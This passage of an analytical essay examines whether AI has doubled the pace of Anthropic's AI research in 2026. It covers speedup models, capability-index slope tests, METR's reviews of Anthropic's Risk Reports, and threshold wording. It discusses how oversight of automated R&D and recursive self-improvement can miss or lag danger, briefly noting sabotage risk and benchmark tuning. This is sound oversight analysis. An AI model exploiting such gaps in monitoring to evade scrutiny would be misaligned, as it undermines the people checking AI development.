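Cotra works backward from the doubled pace that METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI caused the doubling and training compute is still growing at the same rate, software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

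The next step assumes that researchers' work and experiment compute matter about equally, so *a* is 0.5. With no extra chips, the speedup in software progress is then the square root of the researcher speedup, so software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast implies a researcher speedup of 4 to 9 times.

Those figures describe the start of the acceleration. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each improvement takes more work. Before AI, companies made up for this by hiring people and adding chips at a steady rate. When progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out faster but hiring does not speed up to match, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new speed. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason, but stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

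This adjustment grows quickly. Suppose a company used to have to double its research input each year to keep software progress steady, and did so by hiring and buying chips. If software progress then became 2.5 times as fast, that would take a researcher speedup of 6.25 at the start.

After three months, the company has made 7.5 months of normal software progress. Research has become 2^0.625 times as hard, but normal growth in staff and chips has supplied only 2^0.25 times as much input. AI has to make up the difference, a factor of 1.3. It does so only through researchers' work, which counts by its square root, so the researcher speedup has to rise by a factor of 1.3 squared, or about 1.7, to about 10.5. After six months at the same pace, the speedup would have to be nearly 18.

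A tenfold speedup in this sense is extraordinary, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. The estimate is close to the twelvefold average from Anthropic's Slack polls, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But the match does little to confirm the estimate, because the polls were run loosely and the calculated number changes a lot when the assumptions change.

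A seemingly modest acceleration of overall progress can require a much larger researcher speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and stress that this is much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With *a* at 0.5, this acceleration would require a researcher speedup of 5.8 if software supplies half of normal progress, or 4.2 if it supplies two-thirds. These figures don't allow for ideas getting harder to find.

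### Which assumption matters most

The table uses the same formulas to calculate the overall pace from a researcher speedup of 2 or 4. The calculations assume that experiment compute and training compute both keep growing as before, and leave out the effect of easy ideas running out. The last column gives the researcher speedup that would double the pace.

| How software progress depends on researchers | Software's share of normal progress | Pace if researchers are 2 times as fast | Pace if researchers are 4 times as fast | Researcher speedup that doubles the pace |
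|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, *a* = 0.7 | 1/2 | 1.31 | 1.82 | 4.8 |
| Cobb-Douglas, *a* = 0.55 | 2/3 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas, *a* = 0.5 | 2/3 | 1.28 | 1.67 | 6.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas, *a* = 0.5 | 1/2 | 1.21 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Cobb-Douglas, *a* = 0.3 | 1/2 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 39 |
| Intermediate model, *a* = 0.55 | 1/2 | 1.19 | 1.35 | impossible |
| Compute strictly limits output | any | 1 | 1 | impossible |

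A researcher speedup of 2 never comes close to doubling the pace of progress, and a speedup of 4 falls short in every row. If the most favorable assumptions are combined (an exponent of 0.7 and a software share of two-thirds), a speedup of 4 would just be enough, multiplying the pace by 2.1.

How much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress depends most on how well their speed can make up for a shortage of chips. Changing *a* from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the required speedup from about 5x to 39x, and in the two harsher models the pace can't double without more chips. Raising software's share from a half to two-thirds lowers the required speedup only from 9x to 6.3x.

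Using the pace of progress to estimate researchers' speedup is also much riskier than the reverse. With an even split, varying *a* between 0.3 and 0.7 changes the estimated pace for a fourfold researcher speedup only from 1.26 to 1.82. Estimating the speedup from the pace means raising *k* to the power 1/*a*, so the same range of *a* gives answers that differ by a factor of eight. Cotra's tenfold estimate is therefore weaker evidence about Anthropic's researchers than a good direct measurement would be, if one existed.

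The exponent may also explain a dispute between Greenblatt and Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so this suggests that a doubling requires about a 40-fold speedup. Greenblatt was very skeptical and expected a speedup of around fivefold to be enough. Greenblatt also understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about eightfold. But an exponent of 0.3, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, gives 39-fold with an even split. Anthropic has not published its method, so it may have reached its figure another way, for example by treating the survey answers as exaggerated.

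The modest researcher speedups that outsiders estimated in early 2026 gave little reason to expect the pace of progress to double. In April, Greenblatt guessed that AI was speeding up researchers by a factor of 1.55, which under Greenblatt's other assumptions makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. In May, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to explain an acceleration.

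The spring code figures do not imply a doubling either. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the researcher speedup gives an overall pace of about 1.3 with an even split and *a* at 0.5. A researcher speedup of 9 through code alone would require 81 times as much code as before AI. Even if code output has doubled again since the spring, to 16 times the old level, researchers would also need to do about five times as much of everything else (the square root of 16 × 5 is about 9). So if AI has doubled the pace, either it now helps a great deal with choosing experiments and interpreting results, or researchers have had more chips than the old trend predicted.

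Better data on chips would help separate these explanations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Regular figures for experiment compute would show whether *E* has risen above its old trend. Estimating *a* would be harder, because a company would have to see how progress changes when researchers get faster while the supply of chips stays the same. At present, both are growing.

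## Measuring the pace with capability indices

Estimating the pace of progress from how fast researchers work takes several uncertain steps. A capability index avoids those steps by scoring finished models and tracking how fast the best score rises. Anthropic has published scores from its own index since April 2026. These scores are the most detailed public figures on the pace of the company's progress, because it keeps most of its other measures secret.

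No single benchmark could track the pace of AI progress for long, because benchmarks saturate and scores on the harder test that replaces the old one start from a different level. A capability index puts the scores from all the tests on one scale.

### How an index joins old tests to new ones

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses this formula:

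*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *p* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded scores.

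This example uses three invented models released a year apart. Model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. For simplicity, *a* is 1 and each test has a single difficulty, 0 for the old test and 4 for the new one. Scores in brackets are the formula's predictions for tests a model didn't take.

| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | (5%) |
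| B | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| C | 5 | (99%) | 73% |

Progress almost stopped after B when measured by the old test, but doubled when measured by the new one. On the ability scale, each model is two points ahead of the last, so the pace was steady.

A and C have no test in common, so the comparison between them depends entirely on B. If a faulty setup had lowered B's score on the new test to 12%, the fit would put that test's difficulty at 5 and C's ability at 6. Progress in the second year would then seem one and a half times as fast as in the first. A real index has many more links, but it is least reliable where few models connect one group of tests to another.

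The raw abilities have no natural unit, so the people who build an index stretch and shift them to a convenient scale. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### Why ECI and AECI scores don't match

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined 37 benchmarks when Todd described it in May 2026. Anthropic adapted it into the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks when first published. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few models have been tested on both public and internal benchmarks.

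The two indices probably also reward different skills. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while gains at the top of Epoch AI's index come from progress in mathematics. If so, a model that improved mainly at programming would gain more on AECI.

AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that the first published AECI scores gave 130 points to the wrong Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had released two models under that name. Anthropic corrected the mistake with its next system card. The mistake distorted individual scores but not the ratio of a later pace to an earlier one, since stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor.

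AB Statistical Consulting also found that AECI closely tracks METR's task time horizons, with a straight line explaining more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon. From this line it predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Those predictions imply that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about four AECI points, so the points relate to a measure outside the index. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the agreement is little evidence that the index captures the rest of a researcher's job.

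### The slope-ratio test

To check for acceleration, Anthropic takes each model's score at its best setting and keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones. It then picks a break date, fits one line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

In the system card for Opus 4.7, published in April 2026, Anthropic estimated that capability index scores rose by 13.6 points a year across its eight frontier models through Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above that trend, which is less than a month ahead of it. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead.

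How large an acceleration this is depends on when it began. If the model at the break sits exactly on the old line, the ratio is roughly

ratio = 1 + *d* / (*s* × *T*)

where *d* is how many points the newest model is above the line, *s* is the old slope in points a year, and *T* is the number of years since the break. The same 5.8 points make a steep slope if Anthropic gained them in two months, and a gentle one if it gained them over a year.

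| Break date | Ratio if the newest model is Mythos Preview | Ratio if it is Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| One year before the newest model | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With Mythos Preview, the pace at least doubles only if the break falls within the last five months. With Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, none of these break dates gives close to a doubling. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of its own test because it scored below Mythos Preview. The company fitted the first version of the data with three break dates and found that the pace after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the pace before it. Only one model comes after the latest break date, so the data can't show whether that model was a fluke.

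The release date matters too. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the model would have been 4.7 points above the line, and the ratio from Opus 4.6 would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.4.

Anthropic tested the ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable. The company was more worried about its initial choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It also had few benchmarks hard enough for the model, and near-perfect scores give little information about how far a model's ability exceeds what a test requires.

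Todd considered several explanations for the jump. It might have been chance, or Anthropic might have been catching up, since its models had lagged on Epoch AI's index. Outsiders who converted the AECI score to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos Preview roughly on the trend for the whole industry. The company might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, a step it could not keep repeating. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Todd found these explanations more plausible than the other two, that models were learning general agent skills and that AI had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive.

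### The scores after Mythos Preview

Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big models were also above trend. They were, but by about the same margin, so the trend line had moved up without getting steeper.

| System card | New model | Score (95% interval) | Benchmarks used | Earlier models in the same fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 11 | Opus 4.7 154.1, Mythos Preview 158.3 |
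| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 67 | Mythos Preview 158.9 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 40 | Mythos 5 161.3 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | 46 | Mythos 5 159.5, Opus 5 160.7 |

In June, Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been further above the earlier trend line than Mythos Preview was. Instead, Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in about two months, close to the earlier rate. That was only one model, and two months is a short time for a better research assistant to affect the next release.

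The September scores are a stronger test. Anthropic recalculates every score whenever it adds models, so scores from different cards can't be compared directly. Between July and September, Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points, equivalent to about seven weeks of progress, although the model had not changed. But gains within each card can be added. Mythos 5 was 2.4 points ahead of Mythos Preview in June's fit, and Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 in September's. Together, these gains come to 4.9 points in just under five months, or about 12 a year. At double the old pace, Anthropic would have gained about 11 points in that time.

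Anthropic therefore concluded in September that the jump was a one-time event. That conclusion is uncertain, because the error bar for Mythos 5.1 is almost eleven points wide, which is more than nine months of progress at the old rate. Differences between models should be more reliable than the scores themselves, because a benchmark that is too easy or too hard affects every model's score. But Anthropic scored each model on a different number of benchmarks, so these errors don't fully cancel.

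This explanation fits Opus 5 less well. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had stayed on the old trend line, and Opus 5 was the first model in its class to rise above it. If Mythos Preview was ahead mainly because of its size, a model from a smaller class should not have matched Mythos Preview's successor three months later, unless Anthropic had found a way to transfer the larger model's abilities. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and did not interpret it as a further acceleration.

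### The acceleration of 2024

Progress had already sped up once, before AI was doing much AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, added another data point and repeated the process.

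A single straight line predicted three of the measures badly. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them heavily by trial and error on problems with checkable solutions. These models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress had become or whether it was still speeding up.

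A second possible problem is that companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in the days between releases, and its main conclusions held in all four.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on conditions like these. The acceleration seen elsewhere may therefore be limited to the kinds of work that developers trained for. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which might be too little data to detect an acceleration.

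METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After it added longer tasks, the doubling time was roughly four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and roughly three months for models from 2025 alone. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* uses the midpoint of 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It also reports that Epoch AI's index began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024. OpenAI did not release o1, the first reasoning model, until September 2024, so reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration.

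The essay predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Training by trial and error had started from a small share of companies' compute, so they could increase it very quickly for a while, but not once it made up a large part of the total. One reader noted that the 80% time horizon had already followed a similar pattern, improving rapidly up to OpenAI's o3 and then returning to its earlier slope.

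### Why the baseline decides the answer

If progress became two to three times as fast in 2024, a company could report a doubled pace in 2026 without any further acceleration by choosing an older baseline period. Anthropic's policy from February to April 2026 used such a baseline, the pace of 2018–2024. Measured by time horizons, AI was already progressing at twice its earlier speed because of training methods that people had developed.

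The AECI baseline is much harder to double because Anthropic's trend line starts with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, about when the faster period began. Doubling the line's slope means gaining 27 points a year. If the faster period was already two to three times as fast as the years before, the doubled pace would be four to six times the older one.

Suppose a company's pace of progress has risen from 5 index points a year to 13.6 and then to 20. The latest pace is four times the first baseline but only 1.5 times the second. Anthropic's current threshold refers to the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI, which suggests using the second baseline. This is a sensible choice for detecting automation, because a threshold that the discoveries of 2024 could trigger would not measure AI's contribution.

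However, the line extends to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so it includes the first year of coding agents and may be too steep. The eight models do lie close to a straight line, which suggests that AI's contribution grew little over that period, or that something else slowed down as it grew.

Anthropic regards the index mainly as a way to rule out danger. It argues that if progress in capabilities is not speeding up at all, AI cannot be speeding it up. But a steady slope could mean that the old sources of progress are running out, as the forum essay predicted, and that AI is making up the difference. In September, Anthropic called its own use of AI "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". The index can therefore show that the observed pace has not doubled, but it cannot show that AI's share of the work is small.

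### Have discoveries sped up?

A capability index measures how well models do on tests, but not whether people get more done with them. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (first published in August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried to measure the effect on output by plotting public records of discoveries in three fields and looking for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

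Disclosures of security flaws accelerated the most. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. The number of more serious flaws generally grew less, and so did the number that attackers are known to have exploited. One security company counted 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that gap may narrow.

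Mathematics had probably sped up, but METR found it hard to say by how much. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. AI had helped to solve three problems, one only in part, from well-known lists compiled before 2026. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is now stronger because Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on several of the lists. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

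METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to AI research. It followed seven long-running efforts, including a chess program, software for planning problems and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The chess program, Stockfish, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign that the rate is increasing. Participants in the training contest have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, and five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction. But progress in the contest became more regular after September 2025, and some participants may have used AI without mentioning it.

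METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that models could set new records on optimization problems at trivial cost. Ease of checking does not explain the difference, since a program can check whether code runs faster at least as easily as it can confirm a security flaw. Money may partly explain it, as Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. Secrecy may also contribute, because a company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret, whereas people who find security flaws normally report them.

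The public record therefore cannot rule out an acceleration inside Anthropic. It does show that models' scores can rise a lot without a similar rise in discoveries, even in a field where models do well on tests.

### What an index leaves out

The clearest gap in capability indices, as in task tests, is work that is hard to grade. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics. The indices barely test the ability to choose a research direction. If models improve at coding much faster than at judgment, an index will overstate how much closer they have come to replacing researchers.

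Developers also see their benchmark results while they build the next model. AECI consists largely of tests that Anthropic routinely tracks internally, and the company acknowledges that this selection has an effect. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.1 specifically for tasks like one of METR's tests, a restricted contest in fast training. Steady tuning of this kind would inflate both slopes and largely cancel out of their ratio, but tuning that increased over time would look like acceleration.

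The test also detects acceleration late, because the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects research that people did with weaker models. Any contribution from Mythos Preview could appear only in its successors. Anthropic's threshold, by contrast, also covers progress the company expects.

Public scores lag further behind because they include only models that a company chooses to report. In September, Anthropic had at least two internal models that it did not plan to release, and neither appears in the published series. If a company withholds its best models, the public trend can stay level while the gap between public scores and the true frontier grows. In October, METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, using an estimate that included unreleased models.

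## What the companies concluded in 2026

Anthropic uses test scores, survey answers and trend lines to assess risk in its Risk Reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months and which also cover models it uses only internally. The first, in February 2026, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". The second, in August, rated it "low", with less confidence. METR reviewed both reports and agreed each time that the risk was low. But it thought the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion, and that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the warning line by July.

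### February: the model cannot replace a new hire

The February argument concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Its steps were roughly these:

1. Automated research could be catastrophic once AI can do nearly everything people do to advance a key field, such as energy, weapons or AI itself.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early proxy for the others.
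3. A model that cannot do an entry-level researcher's job cannot do the work of the whole research staff.
4. Opus 4.6 cannot do an entry-level researcher's job.
5. The risk is therefore very low, and this also holds for Anthropic's other models, which are weaker.

The third step is hard to dispute, but the fourth needed evidence, and the task tests no longer provided much. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 21.24 of the 45 hard software repairs, just under the cut-off of half, but Anthropic had meant that test to check for a lower level of ability. The model had saturated or nearly saturated most of the first research suite, and it scored 0.613 on the second, just above the cut-off of 0.6.

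So the fourth step depended mainly on the survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on tools and supporting software would more likely than not turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and reported that none thought so. They said the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. Anthropic conceded that the model might be approaching the ability of entry-level staff on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success, so the argument relied on the less well-defined parts of the job.

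Anthropic also looked for signs of acceleration by asking how much extra computation the previous model would have needed to match the new one. On that basis, it estimated with low confidence that progress had been fairly steady for a year.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest rating of the four dangers in the report. It rated sabotage by AI and the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and novel weapons "low". But it also considered automated research the threat most likely to transform the world. These judgments are compatible because the rating covers only the models Anthropic had at the time, and could go out of date with the next model.

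### METR's first review

The most damaging objections in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concern the survey and the first step of the argument. The lowest probability staff could give for a drop-in replacement was "less than 50%", so Anthropic would have received the same answers if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%. That scale is far too coarse to support a claim that the risk of a catastrophe is very low.

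Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that missing answer as a "no". METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the exercise could correct only answers that overstated the risk.

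METR objected to the first step, arguing that research can become dangerous without being fully automated. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the overall direction, progress could speed up enormously even though the model could not replace the research staff. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry cover AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. In February, Anthropic judged that its models did neither, but nearly all its evidence, apart from the estimate of steady progress, was about full automation.

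METR thought the second step was probably right but wanted an argument for it. AI could conceivably automate dangerous research in some other field first, and Anthropic had not compared its models' progress across fields.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. According to its summary of the review, METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. But by April it also had its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

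Anthropic's rating was therefore probably correct, but the best evidence for it came later. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public experience to draw on, and it will never have that evidence for a model it keeps for internal use.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of new models. METR began on March 6 and delivered the final versions on April 27. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model that the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it let METR publish without removing anything. METR said it wanted future agreements to let the company redact only sensitive information, with no power to veto publication.

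### August: faster, but not twice as fast

Anthropic published its second report on August 14, covering events up to July 15, when its strongest models were Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 and was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic's report applies the threshold that the company had reworded a week before the cut-off date, so it had to address acceleration as well as the replacement of its whole research staff.

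Anthropic concluded that its models could not substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Model 2 scored well below the level the company associates with full replacement on CoBench, the test of diagnosing real failures. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) review of the report, a substantial number of engineers had started to say the models might fully replace junior employees within several months.

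In February, the case for very low risk had depended on staff not believing that AI could replace a junior researcher. That argument would have been much weaker in August, and Anthropic's conclusion held because the company now compared AI with its whole staff. This comparison is closer to the danger the company worries about, since nobody thinks automating one junior job would cause a catastrophe. But a company that can rule out only the replacement of its whole staff would notice a problem much later, because it no longer has the earlier warning from the comparison with a junior researcher.

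Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. AI had made the company's internal research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe this research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Mowshowitz understood the company to mean that the acceleration was "just not quite 2x yet".

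This was enough for a verdict of "not met" under the July policy, which requires the pace to be double both baselines. Anthropic's capability index also supported this verdict, because the company did not think AI had caused the Mythos models' jump above the old trend line.

The August position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April estimate that a doubling would take about ten times the boost from AI that it then observed. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic believed four months later that it had nearly reached a doubling. It is more likely that the April estimate was too high than that AI became ten times as helpful in one summer. Greenblatt's view that a fivefold speedup would be enough now looks more accurate.

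SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as writing that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. The most concrete tests had saturated, there were early signs of acceleration, and the remaining evidence required more judgment. Anyone can check whether a model failed a test with a fixed cut-off. An estimate that research is going somewhat less than twice as fast as it would without AI is harder to check, because no one can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without AI.

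The new rating is also hard to interpret because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions. For novel biological weapons, the same report discusses probabilities, with high-end estimates of about 1 in 50 per decade. Anthropic has no agreed probability for automated research. Readers can tell that the company is more worried than it was in February, but not whether it thinks the danger has doubled or grown a hundredfold. Mowshowitz considered "low" reasonable and expected the risk to rise fast.

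Anthropic's August report did more to compare AI research with other fields, a comparison METR had listed as one of the gaps. One person Anthropic interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, AI had not shortened development much, partly because laboratory work takes time and companies had not reorganized around the new tools. The report also covers semiconductors, energy, weapons and other fields, but for most of them it was too early to see an effect. A single interview about robotics is weak evidence, but it fits the assumption that AI will transform AI research first.

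### METR's second review: a line plausibly crossed

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report. This time it had read a private version of the report and extensive internal data it had received for its separate investigation of the company. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold.

METR and Anthropic may still have had similar pictures of the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate of the pace is 1.9 times normal and the true value has a 90% chance of lying between 1.4 and 2.6. The best estimate is below 2, so a company could reasonably report that the threshold is "not yet met". But there is still about a 40% chance that the pace has doubled, so another reader of the same data could reasonably write "plausibly met".

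Which of them should prevail depends on what the threshold is for. Anthropic describes it as a potential early warning, and waiting for a best estimate above 2 would make that warning late, because when the best estimate reaches 2, there is already about an even chance that the true pace has passed 2. Waiting would make sense if crossing the threshold meant that a catastrophe was under way.

The policy does not specify how sure Anthropic must be of a doubling or how far ahead it must forecast. If the pace in July was just short of double and still rising, a six-month forecast would probably have exceeded the threshold, but a one-week forecast might not have. Anthropic could remove most of this ambiguity by specifying a probability and a period, such as a 25% chance of a doubled pace within six months.

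Mowshowitz had predicted in August that the wording of a threshold would matter less than the company's own sense of danger. He expects developers to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have made sensible release decisions so far. He would still like them to honor thresholds in cases they believe should not count, because companies hurrying to release a model will find reasons to excuse it.

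METR's verdict on the July models also came almost four months after the date it describes. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have made about eight months of normal progress in that time. A review this late can't give early warning, though it can still correct the record and influence the next report.

### From system cards to the share offering

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic updates its position in the system cards it publishes with each new model. The September 1 card for Mythos 5.1 was reassuring about the public trend because it treated the jump in index scores as a one-time event. METR, which had ten business days of access to the model, contributed a summary to that card under an unpaid agreement. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

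By the end of September, according to Mowshowitz, the card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. A later card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models gave about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

These numbers may exaggerate how quickly things changed. "At least 1.5" is a minimum, so the best estimate may already have been higher. The numbers may also use different baselines. Part of the increase comes from counting internal models that the public never sees. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from the released models alone that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos Preview, but he no longer finds that argument tenable when the internal models are included.

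The conclusion can therefore depend on which models are counted. Counting internal models makes sense because a developer's own researchers use its best models whether or not customers can. But people outside the company cannot test an unreleased model or check its score.

Anthropic next described its position to investors in a 338-page document filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 for a planned Nasdaq listing, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Six of the nine safety risks listed in the filing concern AI itself, including recursive self-improvement. Anthropic warned that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include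 human extinction*, quotes the filing's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Anthropic made a more specific statement about its own threshold. In early November, as Cotra noted, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In February it had put the same risk at "very low".

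An expected doubling can meet the threshold before it happens. If Anthropic had told investors that it expected the pace of progress to double within months and keep accelerating because of AI, it would have come close to declaring the threshold met. By writing that it "may" meet the threshold, Anthropic could warn investors without deciding whether it had.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan, and notes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He thinks the document plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. This commercial interest is a reason to have someone outside the company check Anthropic's estimates, though it does not make them wrong.

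### How OpenAI's approach compares

OpenAI asks a different question from Anthropic, so their verdicts are not directly comparable. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps each researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would. One extra engineer per researcher would at most roughly double the available labor. The median answer in Anthropic's February survey was that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity. Taken at face value, that would have put the model at about OpenAI's High level, though Anthropic rated its risk very low.

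The operating figures in OpenAI's reports on research acceleration would help to test such a claim, and they are more informative about daily research than a rating of "low". However, OpenAI's work has had weaker independent checking than Anthropic's. OpenAI assessed self-improvement in GPT-5.5 without an outside evaluator, whereas METR has seen Anthropic's private report and internal data, though it could not publish everything it saw.

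OpenAI's definition of High does not specify how to count many copies of a junior system. The automated "research intern" that the company announced in September is, by its name, more junior than the mid-career engineer in the definition. But a researcher could run many copies around the clock, and ten of them might be more useful than one experienced engineer for some projects and nearly useless for others.

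## An outside investigation of Anthropic: how fast, and how much of it is due to AI

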